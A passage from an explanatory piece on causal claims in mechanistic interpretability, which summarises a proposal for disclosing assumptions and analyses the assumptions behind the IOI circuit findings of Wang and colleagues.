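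*Position* proposes that papers say whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. It considers three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science, and *Position* responds that such work can avoid causal language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature, and it responds that researchers already rely on these assumptions, whatever framework they prefer. It gives more weight to the third, that the new sections could become boilerplate, and suggests that reviewers look for real tests.

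### One IOI claim, step by step

*Position* lists three assumptions for Wang and colleagues' circuit: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, patching does not activate parallel pathways, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested the first assumption with a completeness test, and their circuit failed the hardest version.

A claim about content needs more assumptions. Suppose a researcher says that the S-inhibition heads send the position of the repeated name to the name movers, which then copy the other name. This combines several inferences:

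| Claim | Evidence | What one has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The heads affect the answer | Deleting each head changes the logit difference in at least one test | The replacement value removes only the relevant information, and later components don't hide or create the effect |
| They act through the name movers' queries | Patching these paths shifts attention towards the first "John" | The name movers treat a patched query like a normal one |
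| The signal is a position | Activations are largely interchangeable between prompts with the same name order | A harmless swap means the same content, and no other feature varies with name order |
| The signal explains the model's choice | The circuit reproduces 87 per cent of the logit difference | The omitted parts don't change which name wins |
| The heads do this generally | The tests cover 15 sentence templates | Their role is the same on other text |

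The evidence for the first two claims is fairly direct. The third is harder to establish because the first clause contains only two names, so a signal that means "avoid the second name" is indistinguishable from one that means "copy the first". Prompts that introduce three people could tell them apart, since avoiding one name would still leave two to choose from.

The results on errors count against the fourth claim, at least for the prompts that the model gets wrong. They also complicate the third, because the object in the sentence changes what the S-inhibition heads send. The heads may still carry a position, but they also carry other information.

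### The assumption that a role carries over to other inputs

Every test of a role or content uses a limited set of inputs. A researcher who calls a head a name mover, without adding "on these prompts", assumes that it has the same role on other inputs. Judging only by inputs 1 and 3, for example, $B$ in the toy network could be a detector for the number 3. But such a detector would be 0 on input 4, where $B$ is 2.

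Real components can behave in similarly unexpected ways. One of the induction heads that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied also copied words that tend to recur, even outside a repeated sequence. Drori's pruned circuits show that removing the rest of the network can change a node's role, even on the same prompts.

A component sometimes keeps the same role across different tokens or tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues exchanged activations between common and rare tokens without breaking the copying task. Li and Subramani cite a study in which IOI and a task about coloured objects shared 78 per cent of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. But shared heads are weaker evidence than successful swaps, because both tasks could depend on the same general-purpose parts.

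The best way to test the assumption is to choose new inputs on which rival accounts predict different results, and to write down the predictions before running the model. Wang and colleagues' successful prediction about a repeated "Mary" came close to such a test. It is evidence that the circuit uses repetition in one new kind of prompt, but it doesn't show what the same heads do in a news article or a computer program.
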